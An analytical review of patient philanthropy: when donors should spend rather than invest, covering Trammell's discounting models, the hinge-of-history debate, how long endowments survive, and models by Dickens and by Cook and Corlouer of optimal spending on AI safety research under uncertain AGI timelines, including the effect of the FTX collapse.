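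Under logarithmic returns, the share is δ whatever the interest rate. A higher rate is a reason to save because the donor will have more money later, but it is also a reason to spend sooner because that extra money makes each later dollar less valuable. If extra interest doubles the fund by some date, each dollar spent then does half as much good, so the two effects cancel. The first effect is stronger when η is below 1, so a higher interest rate lowers the share, and weaker when η is above 1, so a higher rate raises it.

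Trammell warns that the fund has to include the present value of future donations. A donor with $1 million in savings and another $1 million to come from her salary should spend 2 percent of $2 million, which is 4 percent of her savings. He roughly estimated in the interview that effective altruists were spending 5 percent of their assets a year. Under logarithmic returns, that rate is right only if δ is 5 percent, which he thought a little high.

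American law requires charitable foundations to pay out at least 5 percent a year, though Trammell says charitable trusts are exempt. In the illustration, a 5 percent payout would use up all the interest, so spending would stay at $5 million a year. The 2 percent plan would spend less than that each year for the first 30 years and more each year after that.

### A constant chance of catastrophe

Suppose each year carries the same chance h of a catastrophe that would make all later spending worthless. The chance that it hasn't happened by year t is e^(−ht). Multiplying this by e^(−δt) gives e^(−(δ+h)t), so the donor can add h to δ. A 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe raises the share spent each year from 2 to 3 percent under logarithmic returns, and from 0.7 to 2.1 percent at η = 0.7.

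Wiblin found it strange that such a high risk of extinction would change spending so little. Trammell replied that people who imagine a high risk usually also imagine being able to reduce it. The small adjustment is correct for a danger nobody can do anything about, such as deadly rays from space.

Donors who work on existential risk expect to reduce h, but that alone is not a reason to hurry. Suppose a donor could buy the same permanent reduction in risk now or in ten years, at the same price. With h at 1 percent, waiting carries a 10 percent chance that the catastrophe comes first, while her money grows by 63 percent. She has a reason to hurry if the reduction will cost much more later or will no longer be available.

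Interest rates may also compensate donors for the danger, as Trammell explained in April 2020 in comments on *Phil Trammell*, a post by Pablo (2020) about the interview. If everyone expects an extra 1 percent chance of extinction each year, lenders should demand an interest rate 1 percentage point higher. A small donor who preferred investing before the risk rose should then still prefer it, provided there will be a similar risk to reduce later. He accepted that this condition may not hold. Investors also have to notice the danger, and Trammell believes interest rates rose little during the Cuban missile crisis because people didn't know how dangerous it was.

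### When others fund the same cause

A sole funder with logarithmic returns should never skip a year, because the first dollar in an unfunded year is extremely valuable. She can skip a year if other people will fund it anyway. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) studied funders who pay for the same good but have different discount rates. In the simplest cases, the patient funders spend nothing early and the impatient ones spend nothing later. The impatient funders also have what he calls a "first-mover advantage".

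The example below has three periods and logarithmic returns. An impatient funder, Ivan, has 200 units of money, and each period matters half as much to him as the one before. A patient funder, Petra, has 150 and values all periods equally. The table counts money at its starting value, since interest doesn't affect these choices.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan's choice if he controlled all 350 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
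| Petra's choice if she controlled all 350 | 117 | 117 | 117 |
| Both choose at the same time | 175 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Ivan commits first | 200 | 75 | 75 |

When they choose at the same time, Ivan pays for the whole early period and 25 units of the middle one, and Petra pays for the rest. She gives nothing early because Ivan funds that period more than she would like, and he gives nothing late because she funds that period more than he would like.

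If Ivan can commit first, he spends all 200 early. This takes his 25 out of the middle period, but he knows Petra will replace 12.5 of it with money from the late period. The late period therefore loses half of what he adds to early spending. Even so, Petra does better by her own values than if she had copied his schedule, which would have left only 50 for the late period.

Patience can fail if the patient funder is small and the horizon is short. Suppose Ivan has 340 and Petra has 10, which she saves for the late period. Ivan responds by cutting what he leaves for that period from 48.6 to 40, so her 10 units raise its funding by only 1.4. But over many periods, if Ivan's planned spending halves each period, it falls below 10 by the sixth. Petra can fund that period without his help, and by her values the first units he leaves unfunded there would do about 32 times as much good as units spent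 in the first period. This is why Trammell finds that the relative gain from acting patiently can grow without limit as the patient funder's share of the money shrinks.

Trammell's earlier paper, *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), also lets patient funders subsidise later spending by impatient ones. The patient funders often do best to invest everything until they can afford subsidies that produce the spending schedule they want.

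In his April 2020 comments, Trammell considered two funders with equal money, one perfectly patient and the other about as impatient as most people. He thought the patient one should start spending after about fifty years. A patient fund for raising human consumption might have to wait a thousand years, until it owned a large fraction of the world's wealth. He added that the fund would probably never grow that large, but that waiting would still have the highest expected value.

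For existential risk, the result depends on whether there is a late period to fund. Petra saves because Ivan will neglect the late period. If the main danger arrives in the early period, saving everything leaves her with no influence over it.

### Is the present unusually influential?

The spending rule treats every year as equally good for giving. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history", because humanity's survival depends on what people do in the next few centuries. If he was right, a donor may have reason to spend now.

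MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, tests a bolder claim, that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He measures a person's influence by the expected good they can do by spending a unit of resources directly. This depends on knowledge as well as opportunity, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future was not influential in this sense if they had no way of knowing it. If some later time will be more influential, a donor can try to save money to be spent then.

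MacAskill's first argument is about base rates. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that chance to 1 in 10 takes evidence that is about ten million times as likely if the person is among them as if they are not. The result of a clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance is only about 3 times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't. The arguments for an exceptional danger this century are informal, so MacAskill thinks a mistake in the reasoning is far more likely than the conclusion being true. People notice the events of their own time more easily, and those who want action to prevent extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

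MacAskill also argues that an educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, would have done more good by passing money on to people today than by spending it. Knowledge and moral understanding are still improving, so he expects later donors to have the same advantage over present ones.

He grants that the present is unusual in some ways. Economic growth can't continue near its current rate for long, because after 10,000 years at 2 percent a year, there would be 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth may bring dangerous inventions sooner, so the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. But this doesn't favour the present century over the next few.

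Ord objected to the starting probability in comments on MacAskill's first version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He proposed a Jeffreys prior, a standard way of representing ignorance about how often something happens. If a decisive event hasn't occurred in n centuries, this prior gives it a chance of 0.5/(n + 1) in the next one. The illustration below compares two such priors with the 1 in 100,000 in MacAskill's post, before and after updating on evidence that is 100 times as likely if this is the decisive century as if it isn't. MacAskill considers evidence of this strength in the post.

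| Starting point | Chance before the evidence | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's prior | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Jeffreys prior, 2,000 centuries of human history | 0.025% | 2.4% |
| Jeffreys prior, 100 centuries of farming | 0.5% | 33% |

The same evidence can support very different conclusions, depending on the prior. MacAskill objects that Ord's proposal is too sensitive to the choice of reference class, and the difference between the last two rows supports him. He also objects that it would have predicted the most influential people to have lived in the distant past. The same is true of the illustration, since the Jeffreys prior gives the first century a 50 percent chance. Wiblin, who had read the replies by Ord and others, thought the probability might be about 1 percent before looking at the evidence and 10 percent after.

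The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replies in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that the base-rate argument works only because MacAskill states the claim in an unusual way. MacAskill admits that his version is bolder than Parfit's, which was about the next few centuries. Even if Parfit is right about those centuries, a donor could do better by saving through most of them. Trammell says in the interview that if the next 400 years are all equally important, a fund could do far more good in year 350 than today.

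Greg Lewis, another commenter, pointed out that a donor needs to compare the present only with times her money can reach. MacAskill accepts this and limits the claim to the next thousand years, but still thinks it unlikely that people today are the most influential in that period.

Even the limited claim is stronger than a donor needs to justify spending now. Suppose a donor can spend now or in 100 years. Her money grows by 5 percent a year and other funders' spending by 3 percent, so with logarithmic returns her money would do 6.8 times as much good in a century. The fund has a 61 percent chance of surviving, and humanity has a five-in-six chance, based on Ord's estimate of existential risk this century. Multiplying 6.8 by both chances gives 3.5, so she should spend now if present opportunities are more than 3.5 times as good as those in 100 years, whether or not some later century is better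 still. If other funders' spending also grows by 5 percent, the threshold falls to 0.5.

For a donor concerned only with the transition to advanced AI, the chance that the opportunity lasts matters most. Ord's forecast gives a 10 percent chance that the transition is more than a century away. Replacing humanity's five-in-six chance of survival with this 10 percent lowers the figure from 3.5 to 0.4. Waiting a century would then be a mistake even if opportunities before the transition were twice as good in 100 years as they are now.

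### How long endowments last

The 61 percent chance of survival comes from Trammell. After what he called a cursory look at foundations and institutions from the past thousand years, he estimated that about 0.5 percent of those meant to last, with fairly clear values, lost their money or purpose each year, which implies an average life of 200 years. If that rate stayed constant, 8 percent of funds would last 500 years and fewer than 1 percent would last a thousand.

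He called the estimate very tentative and had no systematic data. His examples in Wiblin and colleagues show several ways for an endowment to fail:

| Endowment | What happened, as Trammell tells it |
|---|---|
| Benjamin Franklin's gifts to Boston and Philadelphia | Franklin wanted them invested for a few hundred years. He thinks Philadelphia spent its money after about a century, while Boston chose investments with low returns. |
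| The Holdeen trust | The founder wanted it to pay his descendants in a thousand years. His children sued and won the money. |
| Medieval religious orders | Orders that began with vows of poverty often had palaces 200 years later. Reformers founded new branches but didn't get the old money. |
| Waqfs, charitable endowments under Islamic law | They came to own perhaps 10 to 30 percent of the economy in Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire. Most lost their property to governments or in the First World War. |

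Trammell thinks Franklin may still have done more good than if he had spent the money at once. Trammell leaves family trusts out of his estimate because the kind of charitable fund he has in mind would not resemble them. This is reasonable, but he also says family trusts have tended to do badly, and choosing the comparison group after seeing which groups failed can make the estimate too optimistic.

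In *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, a forum exchange, one participant argued that a new waqf could have a real chance of surviving for a thousand years even if a billion earlier ones had failed. That is possible if the new one differs from them in some important way. Otherwise, a billion failures and no successes would be overwhelming evidence that the new one would not last that long.

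Uncertainty about the failure rate favours saving. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2 percent a year, the fund has a 42 percent chance of lasting 200 years, which is the average of 82 percent at the lower rate and 2 percent at the higher one. A fund known to have the average rate, 1.05 percent, would have only a 12 percent chance. The donor should still spend more at first than she would if she knew the rate was the lower one, since it may be the higher one.

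The failure rate may rise as a fund grows. A very rich endowment attracts people who want to control it and politicians who want to tax it. Trammell mentions a failed British proposal to make charitable trusts spend 5 percent a year. He suggests many donors could keep separate funds and coordinate their spending, which would make a less obvious target than one enormous foundation. But a large fund can pay for lawyers and lobbyists, so he isn't sure whether size makes expropriation more likely overall.

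An endowment can also fail by keeping to its original purpose. ScotsCare has helped poor Scots in London for about four centuries, and Wiblin suggests that it may now have more money than they need. He also recalls that the Rhodes scholarships were originally open only to white men. MacAskill has suggested replacing a fund's committee members one at a time so that the fund's aims can change gradually.

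*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* suggests that existential risk matters much more than value drift, because people generally try to improve their own lives even without philanthropy. If a fund drifts from its purpose, the world may still achieve some of what its founder wanted, which is impossible after an extinction. Adding the full yearly chance of value drift to δ therefore makes the donor spend too fast if the new trustees would still do some good by her standards.

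### A richer future with fewer good opportunities

Waiting to give might be worthwhile even if the world becomes so rich that money does little good, as Trammell shows with an extreme example. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year and a fund by 4.4 percent, then after 279 years people are 250 times richer and the fund is 165,000 times larger. On his assumptions, giving that money to typical investors in rich countries would then increase welfare more than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. He doesn't recommend doing this, and the example assumes that extra money still makes very rich people slightly better off.

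Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, gives a calculation that instead favors giving now. A donor with $10 billion can save at least 1.8 million lives today, at up to $5,500 each. If she invests it at 7 percent for a century, she will have $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries are as rich by then as the United States is today, saving a life may cost $7.5 million, and she could save only 1.16 million.

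The result depends on stopping after exactly 100 years. Once poor countries have caught up, the cost of saving a life might rise by only 2 percent a year, in line with incomes, while the fund still grows by 7 percent. Waiting would then become better than giving now after about 110 years, or about 180 years with a 5 percent return. Trammell made the general point in his reply on 29 December 2025, arguing that giving at some later date is probably better than giving now, though waiting 100 years in particular may be worse.

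Bouchard also argued that a donor could give poor people the money now and let them invest it themselves, and that if they would rather spend it, keeping it from them for their own good is paternalistic. Trammell answered that people care less about their own future and their descendants than a donor who values everyone equally does. He would do what is best for people and their descendants, even if that means waiting longer than the people themselves would like. The disagreement is as much about values as economics, and it has little bearing on existential risk because future people can't receive the money now and invest it.

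Bouchard then raised political objections, estimating a chance of about 100 percent that governments would outlaw such funds if they grew very large. The post also cites the philosopher David Thorstad's claim that patient philanthropy is already illegal in most Western democracies. Trammell's account of charitable trusts in Britain and the United States suggests that there are still at least some legal ways to do it. But a fund that has to become a large part of the world economy before it starts spending is much more exposed to new laws than one that plans to wait fifty years.

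If a cause becomes popular, a saver's money may also add little to what governments and other donors spend. Trammell considers a case with a two-thirds chance that later funding makes a long-term fund almost worthless. This cuts the fund's expected value to about a third, which he thinks is too small a loss to outweigh the gains from investing for a very long time. Over twenty years, the loss could outweigh the gains, since money invested at 5 percent grows by a factor of only 2.7.

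Trammell's main view has changed little. In 2020 he concluded that patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. On 31 December 2025 he still thought that the practical objections probably didn't outweigh his point about impatience, though he added that they might.

He had already made an exception for AI in the 2020 interview. Advanced AI could make savings more valuable by raising returns or helping institutions keep their purpose. But he agreed that people who expect it to transform the world within about a decade have a fleeting opportunity and should spend a lot now. If it is further away, he thought the answer was ambiguous. Ord's forecast has a median of 2038, just outside that decade, and a substantial chance of earlier arrival. The yearly chance of arrival also varies, so a donor who accepts this forecast can't just add one number to δ and spend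 the same share every year.

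## A fund that does not know when advanced AI will arrive

An example with two periods and invented numbers shows how the chance of early AI affects the amount a fund should spend now.

A fund has 100 units of money. It spends x in the first period, which adds √x to a stock of useful research, and invests the rest. The investment grows by 50 percent before the second period, when the fund spends everything it has left. Advanced AI arrives after the first period with probability q, and otherwise after the second. The good the fund does is proportional to the research it has finished by the time AI arrives.

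Research from the first period counts in both cases, and research from the second counts only if AI comes late. The fund therefore expects to have

√x + (1−q) × √(1.5 × (100−x))

units of research when AI arrives. At the best x, moving a little money from one period to the other gains nothing, so

1/√x = (1−q) × √1.5 / √(100−x).

Squaring both sides and solving for x gives

x = 100 / (1 + 1.5 × (1−q)²).

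The fund should spend 45 units at once if q is 0.1, 58 if q is 0.3 and 81 if q is 0.6. If AI were certain to come late, the fund should spend 40. Even when q is 0.6 and AI will probably come early, the fund should keep 19 units for the second period, because the first few units spent then are very productive. If investment tripled the fund's money between periods, the amount to spend at once when q is 0.3 would fall from 58 to 40.

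### Deciding once a decade

Michael Dickens (2021) models a similar choice over two centuries in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* In his model, all donors to AI safety act as one and decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on research. Everyone dies if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before donors have funded enough research. The arrival date and the amount of research needed are both unknown, and each follows a log-normal distribution, which allows for a best guess that is wrong by a factor of ten. If people survive, donors get a benefit equal to the logarithm of their remaining money.

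| Median date for AGI | Best schedule |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1-2% |
| About 2050 | At most 3% a year, with less after 2050 |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Donors should spend faster if AI is likely to come early, but never more than 5 percent a year. That low ceiling depends heavily on the benefit from leftover money. In an earlier draft, donors cared only about preventing extinction, and they spent much more each decade. In some cases they spent all their remaining money at one point, usually in or just before the decade of greatest danger. Dickens added the benefit from leftover money because he thought the question was trivial without it, since donors should obviously spend a lot on preventing extinction if their money has no other use.

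William Kiely objected in a comment that if friendly AGI can handle all later dangers, the future is so valuable that the money left over hardly matters, so donors should simply maximise the chance of survival. For someone who gives only to reduce existential risk, his objection seems right, and the earlier draft is the better guide.

The logarithm also causes a problem because extinction is worth zero, which makes the value of survival depend on the unit of money. If $1 billion is left, survival is worth 6.9 when donors count in millions and 20.7 when they count in dollars. Doubling the leftover money adds 0.69 either way, which is as good as raising the chance of survival by a tenth in the first case but only by a thirtieth in the second.

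When another commenter asked about labour, Dickens tried the model on a field that had 1 percent of the labour it needed and could expand by 20 percent a year through capacity building, with AGI expected around 2050. The best plan was to only build capacity until 2050 and then put about 30 percent of each decade's labour into research. That plan leaves an even chance that AGI arrives before anyone has done any research. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly.

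### Money, research and influence

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (24 October 2022), Cook and Corlouer present a more detailed model, in which one funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. The funder chooses how much to spend on research and on influence at each moment to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Users can enter their own definition of success and AI timelines.

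The funder's capital, M, earns a return r and shrinks as the funder spends x_R on research and x_I on influence:

M′ = r × M − x_R − x_I

The prime means the rate of change per year. Spending on research adds to a stock, R, made up of technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models that the community controls. With the values Cook chose,

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R.

The last term represents research going out of date. The full formula can also account for research becoming cheaper or more expensive as it accumulates, but Cook's best guess was that these effects cancel.

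Influence, I, is control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal connections or through policy:

I′ = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

Having some influence makes it easier to gain more, which is why I appears on the right. But influence fades with a half-life of 2.8 years, because the companies a community knows well may fall behind. The factor c falls as more groups compete to influence developers. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2 percent as much.

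The two stocks combine into preparedness:

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

Preparedness depends on both finding a solution and persuading the developers to use it. Ten units each of research and influence give a preparedness of 10, while twenty units of research and no influence give only 3.6.

If AGI arrives at time t, the chance that it goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that time:

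Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds, and l sets how steep the curve is. The funder then averages over all possible arrival dates. If p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t and d is the discount rate, the goal is to maximise

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt.

Both kinds of diminishing returns apply here. The exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 make returns diminish within each year, and the S-shaped curve makes them depend on the total.

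To find the best schedule, Cook and Corlouer use optimal control theory, which gives each stock a shadow price. This is the amount that one more unit at a given moment would add to U. On the best schedule, the last dollar spent on research is worth exactly as much as a dollar saved, so

v_M = v_R × 0.3 × x_R^(−0.7)

where v_M is the shadow price of money and v_R that of research. A matching equation holds for influence. If research becomes twice as valuable relative to money, the funder should spend 2.7 times as much on it.

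The shadow price of money must also fall at the rate r. If it fell more slowly, the funder could gain by saving more. The price of research at time t adds up the benefits over every later date s at which AGI might arrive:

v_R(t) = ∫ p(s) × e^(−ds) × (∂Q/∂R) × e^(−0.03(s−t)) ds, for s after t.

Each term is the discounted chance of arrival at that date, times the improvement from one more unit of research, times the fraction of the unit that is still useful. At the end of the planning period, no money is left, and more research or influence would be worth nothing. The published page omits the reciprocal in Q and a minus sign in the shadow price equations, both of which the theory requires.

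A computer solves these equations numerically. Cook and Corlouer warn that it doesn't always find the best schedule.

### Where the numbers came from

The inputs are Cook's estimates, which Corlouer doesn't necessarily endorse. Cook says he "spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more."

| Input | Value | Basis | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | $4 billion | About 15% of the money in effective altruism, rounded down | $1-15 billion |
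| Return on capital | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% | The movement's growth since 2015, then past returns on American shares | 5-40%, then 3-15% |
| Research exponent | 0.3 | The best fifth of spending produces about 60% of the results | 0.1-0.6 |
| Influence exponent | 0.2 | Costs run from about $100,000 a year for a community builder to $100 million for a stake in an AI company | 0.1-0.5 |
| Discount rate | 2% a year | Other catastrophes that would make the work useless | 0.5-5% |

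The exponents have a large effect. With an exponent of 0.3, spending $1 billion on research in a single year produces a fifth as much as spending $100 million in each of ten years, so the funder has a strong reason to spread spending over time, whatever the date of AGI. In the two-period example, replacing the square root with this exponent changes the answers from 45, 58 and 81 to 49, 58 and 76.

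The rate at which research goes out of date, 3 percent a year, looks too low. At that rate, 43 percent of research from 2022 would still be useful in 2050. Cook and Corlouer guess that between 1 and 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. The 3 percent rate is reasonable only if much of the research is on longer-lasting questions.

The 20 percent return is also doubtful, because much of it came from new donors. The model treats their money as interest on savings, so a funder who spends now loses that growth. If the new donors would have come anyway, the funder loses only the ordinary return on investment, and waiting is less attractive than the model implies. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that their model represents new donors poorly, but after some preliminary tests they doubted that improving this would change the advice much.

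### Spending 5 to 35 percent a year

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three forecasts and three levels of difficulty. If AGI arrives in the first year, the chance of success is 25 percent in the easy case, 10 percent in the medium case and 4 percent in the hard case. The success curves also differ in steepness. Reaching a 50 percent chance takes about 5.5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

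The table shows the best average share of capital to spend each year until 2030, followed by the gain in U compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year. Where the paper's text gives several figures for the same case, the table shows the range.

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25%; gain 38% | 30%; gain 39% | 35%; gain 12% |
| 2040 | 18%; gain 18% | 12%; gain 15% | 6-8%; gain 6% |
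| 2050 | 15%; gain 12% | 10%; gain 12% | 5-9%; gain 2% |

The gains are relative, so a gain of 39 percent would raise a 20 percent chance of success to about 28 percent. In the hard case with AGI around 2050, choosing the best schedule barely matters.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community spends at most 3 percent a year and concluded that it should probably spend more. For the largest funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), they divided the $80 million it spent on AI risk in 2021 by a sixth of its $17.8 billion, assuming that a sixth of the money would go to AI risk. Only about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's past grants had gone there. Using a tenth instead raises the spending rate to 4.5 percent, close to the lowest figures in the table. The case for spending more is therefore much stronger for someone who expects AGI around 2030 than for someone who expects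 it around 2050 and thinks the problem is hard.

Cook later estimated how much worse a fund does if it plans for the wrong date. In *How important are accurate AI timelines...*, he compares a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039.

| | If the early forecast is right | If the later forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule built for the early forecast | 21.3% | 12.7% |
| Schedule built for the later forecast | 17.8% | 17.2% |

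The percentages are discounted chances of success. A funder who wrongly plans for early AI loses 4.5 points, and one who wrongly plans for later AI loses 3.5. Spending too fast does more harm here because the funder runs short of money before AGI arrives. According to the summary of Cook's post, funders gain more from learning that AI is coming early than from learning that it is coming later, but the worked example and the analysis both support the opposite. Changing the probability of the early forecast by less than ten percentage points hardly changes the value of the best schedule.

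### Why the S-shaped curve can favour saving or haste

At the bottom of an S-shaped curve, each unit of preparedness raises the chance of success by more than the one before it. Returns diminish only after the chance of success passes 50 percent. A funder near the bottom may want to save until it has enough money to move up the steep part, while one that can already reach that part may want to get there quickly.

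The two-period example shows both effects if a sharp threshold replaces the curve. The table shows how much the fund should spend in the first period.

| What the fund's research achieves | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value proportional to research | 45 | 58 | 81 |
| Value proportional to the logarithm of research | 51 | 68 | 87 |
| Success if research reaches 9 units | 81 or more | 81 or more | 81 or more |
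| Success if research reaches 15 units | 13 to 71 | 13 to 71 | 13 to 71 |

If success takes 9 units of research, the fund can produce them in the first period by spending 81. It should do so even if AI has only a 10 percent chance of coming early, since it will then succeed whether AI comes early or late. If success takes 15 units, the fund can't succeed when AI comes early, because spending everything in the first period produces only 10. It should therefore plan entirely for late AI, even if that has only a 40 percent chance. Spending more than 71 in the first period would leave too little to succeed even if AI comes late.

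Starting capital matters for the same reason. When Cook and Corlouer gave their funder ten times as much money, the best share to spend each year was much higher than when they gave it a tenth as much. The richer funder can start spending towards the steep part of the curve right away, while the poorer one has to save first.

In the model, saving is therefore sometimes the better choice even when AGI is likely to come soon. This happens if success is very unlikely now but would be much more likely at a level of preparedness the funder could reach in a few decades. The discount rate also has to be low, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much. In one such case, the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately was 0.1 percent, and the discount rate was 0.5 percent.

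With a median date of 2050 for advanced AI, the funder should instead spend heavily at once if research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence fades fast or will soon become expensive. Cook and Corlouer thought this possibility deserved more study because the chance to buy influence cheaply would not last.

In a second model, a community has a general capacity that includes people, skills and trust as well as money. It can let this capacity grow or "crunch", meaning use it up on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. Capacity grows by 40 percent a year at first and 20 percent later. If the median date for advanced AI is 2040 or 2050, the community should use no more than about 3 percent of its capacity a year at first. If it is 2030, the figure is 5 to 10 percent.

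In every case, the heaviest crunching comes after the most likely year for AGI, because the community's growth outweighs the falling chance that AGI has not yet arrived. One reader found this odd enough to wonder whether it counted against the model. The result also depends on an optimistic assumption about how fast the community grows. If its capacity grew by 10 percent a year, as effective altruism's membership did by 2018-2020, it would have much less reason to wait.

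### A warning before AI arrives

Funders may learn that AGI is close shortly before it arrives. Cook and Corlouer call this warning a fire alarm. In their model, the funder can then spend part of its remaining money before AGI arrives. U rises by 36 percent if the funder can spend 10 percent of that money over six months, and by 56 percent if it can spend 20 percent over a year.

One would expect a warning to encourage saving, because the fund could then use some of its unspent money even if AI comes early. In the two-period example, a warning does encourage saving if value is proportional to research. If the warning lets the fund spend a tenth of its remaining money before an early arrival, and q is 0.6, the fund should spend 68 in the first period instead of 81.

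But Cook and Corlouer found that a warning raised the best early spending rate. They suspect that it works like extra starting capital, by bringing the steep part of the curve within reach. This could happen if success requires a threshold amount of research, say 12 units. Without a warning, the fund can't succeed if AI comes early, so it loses nothing by saving all its money for the second period, when 150 units of money will buy 12.2 units of research. If a warning lets it spend half of its remaining money before an early arrival, it can succeed in both cases, but only if it has already spent between 47 and 84 units of money. Last-minute spending can then finish the research, as long as the fund has already done most of it.

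The published result may still be wrong. Trammell pointed out that how the model compares spending before and after the warning depends on the unit of money, and Cook confirmed in a later comment that this was the problem. The model raises research spending to the power of 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it. Spending $100 million is therefore 3.2 times as productive before the warning as after it when measured in millions of dollars, and 100 times as productive when measured in dollars. When measured in billions, it is more productive after the warning.

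Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after a warning, so the error doesn't affect them. He planned to use the same exponent in both periods and multiply the later result by a constant, which would remove the dependence on units. He later said he had not computed corrected results. The figures of 36 and 56 percent, and the finding that a warning raises early spending, therefore remain unconfirmed.

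### One funder and a fixed supply of projects

Trammell thought this kind of model was broadly right for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget and can ignore how others respond, but that a donor with only part of the budget has to treat the choice as a game, as in his own work on patient and impatient funders. Cook answered that the community shares a goal and that its work probably doesn't much change how AI companies behave. He added that he first built the model for a smaller field, preventing AI-caused suffering on a vast scale, which had roughly one large funder. He conceded that the assumption of a single funder fits AI existential risk as a whole less well.

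Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness, especially if AGI comes late, is its treatment of outside research. The model assumes that the stock of research grows only through the funder's own spending, although universities and companies also study safety. Leaving outsiders out does no harm if they do very little, and the funder's schedule hardly matters if they do a great deal. The most interesting cases are in between, and the model can represent them only crudely, for example by letting research grow without the funder's spending or by raising the discount rate to allow for someone else solving the problem.

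The model also keeps the exponents constant over time. In 2022, funders had trouble finding enough good projects and enough people to evaluate them. Grants can create new organisations and train more evaluators, so large sums may be easier to spend well later. A funder who raised spending gradually might therefore get better returns than one who jumped from 3 percent to 30 percent in a year, but the model does not account for this.

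Some readers doubted that spending so much more would help at all, because the supply of projects worth funding might be limited and a movement known for wasting money might lose support. In the model, extra money always does some good, and a tenfold increase in research spending still doubles the amount of new research. If the last projects a funder would pay for are harmful, the best spending rate is lower than the published one.

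### The loss of the FTX fortune

Cook and Corlouer estimated the money in effective altruism at $32.3 billion. They added Forbes's figures from 6 October 2022 for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz ($8.2 billion) and the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried ($17 billion) to Todd's figure for other donors ($7.1 billion). More than half of the total was Bankman-Fried's. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, 18 days after the paper came out, and almost all of his fortune disappeared.

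That left $15.3 billion. If 15 percent of it was for AI risk, the starting capital was about $2.3 billion, down from $4.8 billion before the collapse. Cook and Corlouer had already modelled such a loss and found that halving the starting capital lowers U from 0.317 to 0.219, or by almost a third.

The collapse also undermined the 20 percent return. Growth from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in mid-2022 is about 18 percent a year. Growth to $15.3 billion is only about 6 percent a year, below the 8.5 percent the model assumes for the long run. In the model, lower capital and lower growth both reduce the best spending rate. When Cook and Corlouer set growth at 5 percent, the best rate fell but was still above what the community was spending.

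The risk of such a loss has the opposite effect, because money already spent on research can't be lost on an investment. The main version of the model leaves this risk out. Its 2 percent discount rate covers catastrophes that make the work useless, and its invested money always grows.

In the two-period example with q at 0.3, suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that the fund loses all its unspent money between periods. The 1−q in the formula becomes 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, and the best amount to spend at once rises from 58 to 68. Raising the chance of early AI from 30 to 44 percent would have the same effect. If the fund would lose only half its unspent money, the best amount is 61. A fund that can diversify should therefore do so before it speeds up its spending. A movement often can't diversify, because the fortune belongs to a donor who may not want to sell.

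The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking fund, had given about $31 million to reduce AI risk before FTX collapsed. Cook and Corlouer estimated that this was at most 1.9 percent of the money the fund was likely to devote to the problem. If it had given 12 percent, their figure for medium difficulty and a 2040 median, it would have given about $200 million. This seems a strong argument against waiting, but it applies better to an honestly acquired fortune held in one risky company. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers, so some of the $200 million would not have been his to give.

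On 29 November 2022 Cook added a version that draws most of the inputs at random, including a return that can be negative. If a funder has to spend the same share every year, the best share is 4 to 6 percent. If it can change the share once, in 2030, the best rates are about 8 percent a year before then and 6 percent afterwards. These figures are near the bottom of the original range of 5 to 35 percent. The highest rates in that range come from cases in which the median date for AGI is 2030, and most funders aren't that confident. Cook used few samples. He also allowed for spending after a warning, and expected higher rates without it.

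### Models from 2026

In Cook and Corlouer's model, preparedness matters only at the moment AGI arrives. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan instead spreads the danger over a period that starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan considers how one AI company should divide its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers during this period. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and in Gan's main scenario it carries a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI.

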